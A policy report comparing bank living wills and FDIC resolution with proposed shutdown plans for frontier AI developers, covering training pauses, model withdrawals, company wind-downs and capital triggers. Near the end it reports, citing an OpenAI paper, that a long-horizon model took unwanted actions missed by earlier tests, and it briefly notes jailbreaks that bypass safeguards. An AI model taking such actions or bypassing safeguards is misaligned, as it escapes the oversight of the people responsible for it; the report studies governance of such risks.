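# Bank living wills and AI shutdown plans: where the comparison fails and what still transfers

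## How banks plan for failure and what AI developers would be planning for

A living will, or resolution plan, is a document in which a large bank explains how it could close or split up in an orderly way if it failed. Governments began to require these plans after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when they spent public money to rescue large financial firms because they saw no safe way to let the firms collapse. Some writers on AI governance propose that frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, should also plan for stopping. They might stop training, remove a model from use or close the company. How much they can learn from banks depends partly on the specific purpose of a living will and partly on which kind of stop they are planning.

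The term "living will" comes from medicine, where it means a patient's instructions for treatment when they can no longer decide for themselves. In *Too Scared to Use*, Zhang (2026) tentatively traces the term's use in banking to a June 2009 speech by Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England.

### Why an ordinary bankruptcy is dangerous for a bank

Most companies that cannot pay their debts go through bankruptcy, usually by filing for it themselves. In the United States, the filing stops creditors from collecting while the court sorts out who gets what. If the company is closing, a trustee sells its assets and pays creditors in an order fixed by law. If it is trying to survive, it keeps operating while it negotiates new terms for its debts. Either process can take years.

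A bank cannot easily wait that long. It promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it out, so it can never pay everyone at once. Congress set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to insure deposits and take over failed banks. Before then, according to Zhang, winding up a failed bank took about six years, and depositors recovered only a fraction of their savings. Any depositor who knew this had good reason to withdraw at the first rumour of trouble, and a bank could fail simply because enough of them did. Roughly nine thousand US banks failed in the four years before the FDIC existed.

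The failures also did slower damage. Failed banks in that period stopped all operations at once, and other lenders could not easily take over what their loan officers knew about local borrowers, such as who was reliable and whose business was only having a bad season. As a result, sound local firms lost their credit along with unsound ones.

The modern case lawmakers had in mind was Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) reports that Lehman had $700 billion in assets, more than 7,000 legal entities and more than 900,000 positions in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its officials thought an orderly dissolution might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned they would get no support,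 and they filed early the next morning. The bankruptcy rule that stops creditors from collecting did not cover derivatives, so Lehman's trading partners rushed to terminate their contracts and then disputed the amounts owed. In one dispute, Lehman claimed $484 million from a partner that claimed $217 million from Lehman. A $62 billion money market fund that held Lehman's debt also announced losses, and within the week investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds, which were a main source of short-term credit for the rest of the economy.

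On 16 September the authorities instead rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG), lending it $85 billion in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company. Congress then authorised up to $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, of which, by Zhang's account, about $245 billion went to banks. AIG and most of the other firms later repaid what they had borrowed, with interest. The public stayed angry because taxpayers had carried the risk of losses at firms whose profits they had never shared.

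Lawmakers wanted a way for a large financial firm to fail without a Lehman-style panic or an AIG-style rescue. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said in May 2010 that the aim was for managers to lose their jobs, shareholders and creditors to take the losses, and taxpayers to owe nothing. The Dodd–Frank Act became law that July. Title I requires large financial companies to write living wills, and Title II lets the FDIC take over a financial company when an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger financial stability. The Act also restricted the Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans to individual firms, which it had used for several of the 2008 rescues.

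### Recovery plans and living wills

A recovery plan sets out how a bank in serious trouble could save itself. The Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Recovery Planning for Certain Large Domestic Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a letter of guidance to eight large US bank groups, defines a firm as in recovery when it faces considerable financial distress but could reasonably return to strength by acting in time. Senior managers run the planning, the board of directors oversees it, and the firm gives the Federal Reserve a copy of the plan every year. The plan contains triggers that mark the start of recovery, such as a fall in capital below a chosen level, and options for responding, such as conserving cash, cutting back risky positions or selling a business. For each option, managers name the officials in charge, estimate how long it would take, list the obstacles and work out the effect on any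 operation that the financial system depends on.

The letter contains no procedure for rejecting a recovery plan, so supervisors who find one weak have to press for changes through ordinary supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 2026), which supervises national banks, has withdrawn its own 2016 recovery planning guidelines. It estimated that the guidelines required about 32,000 hours of work from each of 21 banks, and it judged that plans built on hypothetical scenarios would probably be of little use in a real one. Some opponents of the repeal replied that the planning itself teaches each part of a bank what its job would be under stress.

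A living will is a plan for when recovery has failed. Section 165(d) of the Dodd–Frank Act requires the company itself to write it. This requirement applies mainly to bank holding companies, the parent companies that own a bank and its sister businesses. It covers those that regulators class as important to the global financial system and any other with at least $250 billion in assets. The largest and most complex groups file every two years, and most others file every three. The company must describe its ownership structure, its assets and obligations, and the financial firms to which it is exposed, and provide a strategy for its own resolution. The Federal Reserve requires each plan to have a public part and a confidential part.

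*Resolution Plans* (2019), in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines two terms that show what that strategy has to achieve. A "rapid and orderly resolution" is a reorganisation or liquidation under the Bankruptcy Code that takes a reasonable time and substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. "Critical operations" are those whose failure or discontinuance would threaten that stability. The broader term "critical function" means a service, such as payments, whose sudden end would harm people outside the firm. A living will succeeds if such services continue, even if the company does not survive.

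Zhang points out that this arrangement is odd because the plan has to assume the same bankruptcy process that proved so harmful when banks went through it. The large groups address this with a strategy called single point of entry, in which only the parent company enters bankruptcy and its subsidiaries, including the bank that holds the deposits, stay open. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), the eight largest US groups had all adopted it by 2019.

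The bankruptcy setting also helps explain why the company writes the plan. Gould (2026), the head of the OCC, said in a speech that a company's managers prepare its bankruptcy and submit a plan to the court, whereas the FDIC makes the decisions when it takes over an insured bank. Gould therefore objected to a separate FDIC rule under which large insured banks write plans for their own takeover. The FDIC has since proposed to cut the information it collects under that rule by more than half (Seay, 2026).

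The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each living will jointly, and both must agree to reject it. The eCFR's *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans* distinguishes shortcomings from deficiencies. A shortcoming raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, and the company can deal with it by its next filing. A deficiency could undermine the plan's feasibility, and the agencies identify deficiencies when they find a plan "not credible" or unable to support an orderly resolution. The company then normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan, including any changes it proposes to its business.

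If the revised plan is late or inadequate, the eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* allows the agencies to impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the company's growth and activities. After two more years without an adequate plan, they may order the company to sell parts of its business if they judge the sale necessary for an orderly resolution.

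In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, J.P. Morgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo and gave the banks until 1 October to fix them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find Certain Bank Living Wills ‘Not Credible’* (2016). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that, ten years later, the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the latest plans of the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign ones. That finding is about the plans themselves and does not establish how well they would work in a crisis.

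The American system leaves the resolution plan chiefly to the company. In the European Union, a public resolution authority writes it, and in the United Kingdom, the Bank of England does so with information that the bank supplies. Banks in both places write their own recovery plans, and in the European Union the bank's supervisor reviews that plan.

### From Friday evening to Monday morning

Resolution is the legal process by which an authority takes over a failing bank and sells, restructures or closes it. More than 3,500 US banks have failed since 1933, and the FDIC has handled so many that it has a standard routine for resolving a bank over a weekend.

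Preparation starts earlier if there is time. Another bank will not make a good offer for a failing one without first inspecting its loans, deposits and internal reports. The FDIC's *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), a speech on the failures of 2023, therefore emphasizes a bank's ability to open an online data room to bidders quickly. Bidders with incomplete information offer less, and the deposit insurance fund covers the difference.

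On Friday evening the authority that granted the bank's charter closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the FDIC takes control of the bank's operations and assets. Unlike in most bankruptcies, the bank's managers do not choose the timing, and a court supervises the process only in limited circumstances.

It then separates what has to continue from what can stay behind. Shareholders' stakes and many unsecured debts stay behind, and their holders receive whatever is left after the FDIC sells assets and pays higher-ranking claims. Depositors lose nothing up to the insurance limit, but they may lose some of what they hold above it unless a buyer takes on those deposits too or the government makes an exception.

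In about 71 percent of bank failures since 1933, another bank bought assets of the failed bank and took on its deposits. By law, the FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. If no buyer is ready, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that keeps the accounts and contracts running until a sale. The FDIC considers this much less desirable than an immediate sale for large regional banks, because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank kept losing deposits and value in bridge banks after they failed in March 2023.

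The bank opens on Monday morning, though it may have a new owner. Depositors can access their money and borrowers have someone to repay. Selling the leftover assets and settling claims takes much longer, but few customers have any reason to notice.

A global bank group is too large and complex to sell in a weekend, so the FDIC has designed a variant for Title II. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must normally recommend the takeover, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. If the company's directors do not consent, a court has 24 hours to review the decision. The FDIC then creates a bridge company and moves nearly all of the parent's assets into it, including the subsidiaries. It leaves the parent's shares and unsecured debt behind to absorb the losses. Regulators require the largest groups to keep enough of both to do this,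 which is known as loss-absorbing capacity.

The FDIC would also appoint a new board and chief executive and remove the managers responsible for the failure, while most staff kept their jobs and the subsidiaries stayed open. A public credit line could supply cash in the meantime. If the proceeds of the resolution did not fully repay it, other financial companies would have to cover the shortfall. The FDIC expects the process to take nine months or longer, and in 2024 it acknowledged that no global group had yet gone through it.

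### What an AI developer would be planning for

"Shutdown" has a less precise meaning for an AI developer than "failure" has for a bank. In this report, a shutdown plan is a plan made in advance for a training pause, a model withdrawal or the winding down of the firm.

A training pause is a temporary halt to training or developing a model. Training is a long computation that sets the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Suppose a company is ten weeks into a training run when a test shows that a saved intermediate copy gives useful help with altering a dangerous virus, and the company has no reliable way to block that help. Managers stop the run, restrict access to the copy and use the computers for other work. Customers are unaffected because the older model they use stays online. The plan has to specify who can order the halt, what staff may do with the saved copy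 during the pause, and what evidence would justify resuming training.

A model withdrawal ends or restricts access to a model that people already use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early and detailed treatment of such withdrawals, bases its method on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and its outline of that method does not mention living wills. The paper groups a developer's options by kind: blocking particular users, limiting how many outputs the model produces in an hour, removing features or filtering outputs, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down, which may mean taking it off the market or even destroying it.

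One of their hypothetical cases shows that a withdrawal can be partial. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, and users discover that they can now build software agents that run without interruption. Journalists reveal that opposition forces in a small country have used such agents to try to destabilise its government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It informs its customers, the relevant agencies and other developers, and lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

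A complete withdrawal would be harder on customers. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort urgent referrals from routine ones, and the developer discovers a fault serious enough to switch the model off for everyone that night. By morning the hospitals need another model, or staff who can do the sorting by hand. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include fallback options for customers in the preparation stage. They also limit their proposal to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls. Outsiders who have the model weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves, and the developer has no dependable way to stop them.

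A firm wind-down is the orderly closure of the company itself. Suppose a developer's investors decline to put in more money, and within two months it will be unable to pay for its data centres. Nobody has found anything dangerous in its models. The directors decide to close the company. Staff leave, customers have to move their work elsewhere, and somebody has to decide what happens to the model weights, which a liquidator may see as the company's most valuable asset.

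Each event can happen without the others. A company can pause training and keep selling its existing models, or withdraw one model while it trains the next. It can also go out of business and leave its models running under a new owner. In each case something different stops, and different people depend on it. The comparison with banks may therefore hold for one event and fail for another, so anyone arguing for "living wills for AI" has to specify which event they mean.

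Many frontier AI developers already have a document that resembles a plan for stopping. It is called a frontier safety framework, and it is a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In its framework, a developer typically names some dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, describes how it will test for them, and sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place before it develops or releases a model that has them. It may also name conditions under which it would pause.

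A framework differs from a living will in that it helps a working company decide whether it may go on, while a living will assumes the company has failed and sets out how to close it with the least harm to others. In the example of the interrupted training run, the framework would include the virus test and the result that counts as too dangerous. A shutdown plan would include the rules for the saved copy, the names of the people who can restart the run and the evidence they would need. A company could publish a thorough framework without having written down any of the contents of a shutdown plan.

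## Views on how far the bank model suits AI

Few writers have compared living wills with AI shutdown plans directly. Most of the debate is about whether bank regulation as a whole suits AI, and it treats living wills as one rule among several. The most explicit proposal is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which describes an early warning system covering the AI models developers use inside their own companies. The paper also lists where the comparison with banks fails.

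### Turning a discovery into action

Mehta begins with two problems that bank regulators had before 2008 and that now exist in AI. Someone may discover a risk without anyone acting on it, and officials who check firms one at a time may miss a danger building up across all of them. Developers and outside testers now have better tools for finding dangerous capabilities, but much less exists to ensure that a finding reaches people who can respond in time. A jailbreak, a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models before any one company finishes its review.

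Bank regulators responded to the crisis with new rules, many of them in Basel III, a set of international standards that each country puts into its own law. Mehta pairs six of the post-crisis mechanisms with counterparts for AI.

| Mechanism in banking | What it does for banks | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | A bank with riskier assets must fund more of its business with its owners' money | Developers do more testing and independent auditing when a deployment is riskier |
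| Tier for globally important banks | The strictest rules fall on banks whose failure would threaten the whole system | The strictest rules fall on the leading AI developers and major suppliers of computing power |
| Counter-cyclical buffers | Banks build up extra capital during credit booms | Controls tighten while capabilities advance quickly and relax in calmer periods |
| Public disclosure | Banks publish standard figures on their risks and capital | Developers publish their computing use, safety test results and numbers of incidents |
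| Living wills | Banks plan for their own orderly failure | Developers write "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" |
| Technical capacity at central banks | Officials can check banks' figures for themselves | A government unit with machine learning experts checks developers' claims |

Mehta groups all six under Basel III, but the US living will comes from the Dodd–Frank Act. The other five apply while a company is still operating normally. Mehta wants an AI living will and argues that people who agree in advance how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model will find hidden dependencies before a crisis.

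Mehta uses a worked example in the paper for another purpose, but it also suggests what a hidden dependency might look like. A developer gives an AI agent to about 400 of its researchers. The agent has no outside customers, but it writes to the automated pipeline that builds and tests the company's software, and production systems use the results. Managers who had to stop the agent overnight might unexpectedly interrupt a product. Writing a shutdown plan would require them to trace that link beforehand, much as a bank has to work out which of its businesses share staff and computer systems.

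Mehta uses this agent to show how a measurement could lead directly to a restriction. The main score multiplies the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. The agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, officials use the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25, and get 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it only because of the developer's incomplete disclosure. The agent has also had too little testing and does not behave safely under pressure reliably enough. The developer must therefore cut the agent's connection to the software pipeline until an independent audit, stop giving it more users or tools, and arrange further outside evaluation.

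Reports of dangerous findings would go to a government coordinator, who would pass them to specialists independent of the company. The specialists would already have an agreed plan for isolating a system or revoking access to it, so nobody would have to work out during an emergency who was responsible.

Mehta notes that earlier frontier safety frameworks contained part of such a plan. Anthropic's 2023 policy included commitments to pause, but a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta thinks this makes a formal equivalent of the living will more necessary. That is a plausible reason for having a shutdown plan, but Mehta says little about what the plan would contain. Shutdown plans get one row of a table, with no account of who would write them, who could reject them or what would trigger them. The system would also start as a voluntary pilot.

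### Borrowing from finance without living wills

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision, a style of regulation rooted in the oversight of banks. Supervisors can see a company's private information and have discretion to act on it. A bank supervisor may read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, examine a new product before its launch and require changes.

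Wills would start with a law that forbids AI companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. The companies would then send regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more information or observe internal meetings. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

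Wills argues that detailed rules could soon be out of date or hold back useful work, because many of the worst risks from AI are still speculative and companies know far more about their models than governments do. Supervisors can learn first and intervene later. They can also find out about models that a company uses internally and has not announced.

The drawback of supervision is that it gives officials a great deal of discretion. Wills warns that they may use it arbitrarily, or defer too much to an industry that can offer them much higher salaries. Companies may be unsure what the law requires of them, and hackers may target the secrets that supervisors hold. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore accepts supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision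 could succeed, and thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

This argument also applies to shutdown plans, though Wills does not propose them. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can reject a living will partly because their staff know enough about the bank to judge whether its plan would work. A developer's shutdown plan would need readers with similar knowledge and access. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether the plan would work.

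In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. They contrast banks with drug makers, which can rarely do anything to make a drug suddenly riskier once it is on the market. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking. A system used by hundreds of millions of people needs constant monitoring, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and a single successful attack could disrupt businesses across the economy. Some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or sabotage by an employee, are not properties of a model.

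They also think rules about models are hard to write. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Lawmakers could use dangerous capabilities as the threshold instead, but companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

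Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company might try to escape by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but they reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller developers. They argue that rules for the largest companies would still be necessary in that case but might not be adequate, and they admit to having no very good answer for the rest.

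They take no position on what the law should require of the companies it covers, so they neither support nor oppose shutdown plans. But their argument is relevant to who should write one. US law already applies living wills to whole bank groups, and similarly, only an AI company as a whole can plan its own wind-down. Withdrawing a single model requires instructions specific to that model and its users. A developer might therefore need one company-wide plan with separate parts for its main models.

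Several other proposals draw on finance. Peter Conti-Brown, a Wharton professor, discusses bank-style supervision and stress tests for AI companies in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites. It recommends the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, as an example.

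An article in Lawfare favours a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that enforces rules on its members under a government supervisor, as such bodies do for US stockbrokers. The article notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has long experience of overseeing these bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

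### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank rules may work only because of the accounts, markets and institutions that surround banks. Mehta names four such supports that AI lacks.

A bank's assets must equal what it owes plus its owners' stake, so an auditor can check one figure against the others, and a loss on loans shows up as a fall in capital. No such equation holds for what an AI model can do. Supervisors may also find the model itself hard to inspect. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) is about banks that use AI, not AI developers, but its contrast between traditional scorecards and AI models is relevant. A bank's scorecard was a short, fixed list of weighted factors that a supervisor could understand and trace to the bank's own documents, whereas AI models change continuously and behave partly by chance.

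Lenders also monitor banks. When they lose confidence in a bank, they charge it more or stop lending to it, which warns supervisors and puts pressure on managers. Mehta sees no comparable way for an AI developer's business partners to keep repricing the risk the developer creates. Investors do value AI companies, but mainly on their expected profits.

The two industries also move at different speeds. Credit booms take years to build, while Mehta puts the cycle of AI capabilities at weeks to quarters. If shutdown plans followed the two- or three-year cycle of living wills, officials could still be reviewing the plan for a model its developer had already replaced.

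Finally, a central bank can act as lender of last resort in a panic, supplying banks with cash until the panic passes. Nobody has a similar tool for a harmful AI system that has begun to spread. Mehta recognises that this difference partly supports planning, since preparation matters more when no rescue is available.

Mehta then raises an objection a critical reviewer might make. Without these conditions, the proposed scores are estimates built on other estimates. AI may change too fast for officials to form a judgement, and the agency Mehta suggests as host currently has little inclination to enforce anything. The scheme's ratios and tiers would make it look rigorous, and people might trust it when they should not.

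The research agent example shows how easily this could happen. Its testers logged 1,680 hours of work, but Mehta's formula counts only 588 of them, because it gives less weight to testers who are less independent of the developer or have less access to the model. The agent needed 1,000. The developer's own team gets the biggest reduction, with its 1,200 hours counted at 0.3 of their value. If the formula had rated the team's independence at 0.7, the figure it uses for outside contractors, the total would have been 1,068, and the agent would have passed this part of the assessment without any change to the agent or the tests. Mehta's numbers are illustrative, but officials would have similar arguments over real ones.

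Some banks have exploited this kind of latitude by choosing favourable assumptions in the internal models they used to calculate their own risk. Under a later version of Basel III, a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. In the same spirit, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI.

But a standard method needs agreed measurements. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

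Supervision can fall short even when all the supporting conditions are present. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) starts from the spring of 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. They were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by assets, before adjusting for inflation. All three had audited accounts, market prices and supervisors.

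These objections apply most strongly to numerical scores. A shutdown plan is largely a set of instructions, which a developer's staff can test in a drill by switching a model off, timing how long it takes and seeing what stops working. But managers cannot learn from a drill when the danger is great enough to use the plan for real. For that they need the measurements that are missing. A plan can also create false assurance if a regulator approves it and nobody ever tests it.

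### Treating models more like aircraft

Anthropic based its June 2026 proposals on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, without arguing against the bank model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He previously favoured laws that only made developers disclose their safety practices and incidents, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a more detailed law might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Under the proposals, developers would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet the standard.

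A longer framework from Anthropic (2026) sets out how this could work. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review their conclusions. If the tests were missing or inadequate, or if they showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on access to models already in use.

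Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests ways to restrain them, such as requiring the agency to ask a court for every remedy or to rely on specified violations rather than its own view of the risk. Axios expected the proposals to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Khan contrasts the proposals with OpenAI's plan from the same month, under which a government centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

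The main attraction of the aviation model is that someone outside the company can refuse approval before harm occurs. A living will helps only after a bank has failed. If releasing an AI model could cause a disaster, preventing the release matters more than any plan for dealing with the consequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is a problem for this approach, since drugs are their example of a product that frontier AI does not resemble. A test before release cannot settle whether a model is safe if its safety also depends on later changes and on how well the company protects it. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by calling for a report on the company's overall risks at least every six months. It also uses company size to help decide which companies are covered. Both features would be familiar to a bank regulator. Wills lists aviation safety among the fields where supervision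 is well established. The two models differ more in the kind of event they are designed for than in how closely officials watch a company.

The aviation model also needs reliable tests. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. An agency deciding whether to block a release would therefore face much the same shortage of evidence as an official calculating one of Mehta's scores.

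The power to withdraw a model does not remove the need for a plan either. In the earlier hospital group example, an agency's order would require the model to stop but would not specify what the hospitals should use instead. Anthropic's list of obligations for developers includes testing, reporting and security, but not a plan for carrying out such an order. The proposed remedies concern deployment, so they would apply more readily to a model withdrawal than to a training pause.

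Amodei gives a reason to be wary of any detailed plan. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei warns that a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily direct 95 percent of a company's compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. The OCC had a similar worry about hypothetical scenarios when it withdrew its recovery planning guidelines. Amodei also does not expect the aircraft comparison to last indefinitely, because the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials, and governments might then need stricter rules.

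### Keeping the function and changing the form

Mehta responds to the charge of false assurance by arguing that a bank rule's function can transfer to AI even when its particular thresholds and procedures cannot. On this view, AI developers do not need anything like a capital ratio, as long as some other rule makes them take more care when their models become riskier.

The purpose of a living will is to make people work out, before a crisis, how a company could stop without serious harm to outsiders. Its form includes the Bankruptcy Code, debt that investors stand to lose and a fixed filing schedule. An AI developer could discard that form entirely and still pursue the same purpose.

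This is a fair reply to the simple objection that AI developers are not banks, but it can make the comparison too easy to defend. If the function of a living will is just to prepare for trouble, a fire drill has the same function, and there is nothing special to learn from banks. A more exact description of the function may bring back the conditions that AI lacks. For instance, the FDIC's strategy for a large bank group relies on loss-absorbing capacity, which helps only with losses that money can cover.

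Mehta proposes a way to test whether the functions transfer. Teams would act out events such as an insider's attempt to steal an AI agent or a sudden jump in capabilities at several companies. Observers would measure how quickly people sorted the reports, how many adopted the countermeasures and how long an intruder stayed in the system. Mehta would then adjust the scores or accept that they had failed. The paper contains no experiments, so the claim that the functions transfer remains a hypothesis.

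For shutdown plans, that hypothesis faces four difficulties. Financial distress triggers a bank's plans, but an AI developer may be most dangerous when it is thriving. The losses from a bank failure are mainly financial, while those from a dangerous model may be physical and irreversible. A living will is meant to keep critical functions running, whereas a shutdown plan may be meant to stop a model. Finally, a bank that takes over a failed rival's deposits helps to contain the damage, but an AI developer that carries on after a rival has paused may build the same dangerous model itself.

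## Insolvency as a trigger compared with danger that grows with success

Greater capabilities may make an AI model more dangerous while also helping it sell. If a shutdown plan started only when the company's finances failed, as a bank's does, it could go unused through the most dangerous period. This is a problem for training pauses and model withdrawals, but insolvency is as natural a trigger for winding down an AI company as it is for winding down a bank.

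### How the capital categories work

A bank's capital is roughly the funding it does not have to pay back, mostly its owners' equity. US regulators compare capital with assets in several ways. The eCFR's *Minimum capital requirements* sets the minimum for common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, at 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In that total, a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The minimums for broader definitions of capital are 6 and 8 percent. The leverage ratio, which compares capital with all assets regardless of risk, must be at least 4 percent.

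Since 1991, US law has tied these ratios to increasingly severe responses, known as prompt corrective action. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 8, so it owes 92 to depositors and other lenders. Its borrowers default and it loses 6.2. It now has assets of 93.8 but still owes 92, so its equity is 1.8. That is 1.9 percent of its assets, below the 2 percent threshold for the lowest category. The table shows how much this bank would have to lose to enter each category, using only the leverage ratio and assuming all its equity is tangible, meaning that none of it rests on assets such as goodwill.

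| Category | Ratio of capital to assets | Loss that puts the example bank there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 percent or more | Up to 3.1 | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 to 5 percent | 3.2 | Limits on taking deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3 to 4 percent | 4.2 | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 percent | 5.2 | Supervisors can make it raise capital, sell itself or replace managers |
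| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 percent or less | 6.2 | Supervisors must normally appoint a receiver within 90 days |

The example bank is still solvent at the last line because its assets exceed its debts by 1.8. Congress set the line above zero so that supervisors would close a bank before its losses reached the deposit insurance fund. Supervisors can take longer than 90 days only if they document why another course would work better.

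Under the rules in the eCFR, the Federal Reserve can treat a bank it finds in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower. But it cannot use this power to move a bank into the lowest category, which depends on the ratio alone.

These categories apply to the insured bank, but the living will covers its parent company, which would file for bankruptcy separately. In their guidance, regulators therefore ask the largest groups to set their own triggers, based on capital and liquidity, so that the directors file while the group can still afford to carry out its strategy.

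### A dangerous model at a healthy company

Suppose an AI developer's revenue doubles in a year because its model can work on software for a full day without help. Its next model, still in training, can work for a week, and testers find that it can also break into well-defended computer systems. The developer has more cash than last year, investors value it more highly, and the test result would probably raise next year's sales forecast. A supervisor who looked only at its finances would have no reason to intervene, even though the test result ought to worry them.

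The same trait can make a model both useful and risky. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helped a model with hard, open-ended problems but gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused staff access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

Still, commercial success is a poor measure of danger. A developer could double its revenue by making its model cheaper or better at customer service, without making it better at breaking into computers. A model with dangerous abilities might also earn nothing because the developer has not released it. Neither strong nor weak finances can therefore be the trigger. A developer needs a trigger based on the danger itself, or at least on the gap between what a model can do and what the safeguards can contain.

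### What the capital ratios missed in 2023

Bank triggers are less dependable than the table suggests. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had common equity of about 15 percent of its risk-weighted assets and a leverage ratio of about 8 percent. The top regulatory category, "well capitalised", requires 6.5 and 5 percent. On its reported figures, the bank was still in that category when it failed ten weeks later.

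Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of the loss did not reduce its capital ratios. The notes to its accounts listed a loss of about $15 billion on those bonds, while the parent group's total equity was about $16 billion. Subtracting the whole loss from both equity and assets would have left about $1 billion of equity on $197 billion of assets, or roughly half a percent. That calculation is too harsh for a bank that can hold its bonds until they mature and pay in full, but Silicon Valley Bank could hold them only as long as its depositors left their money in the bank.

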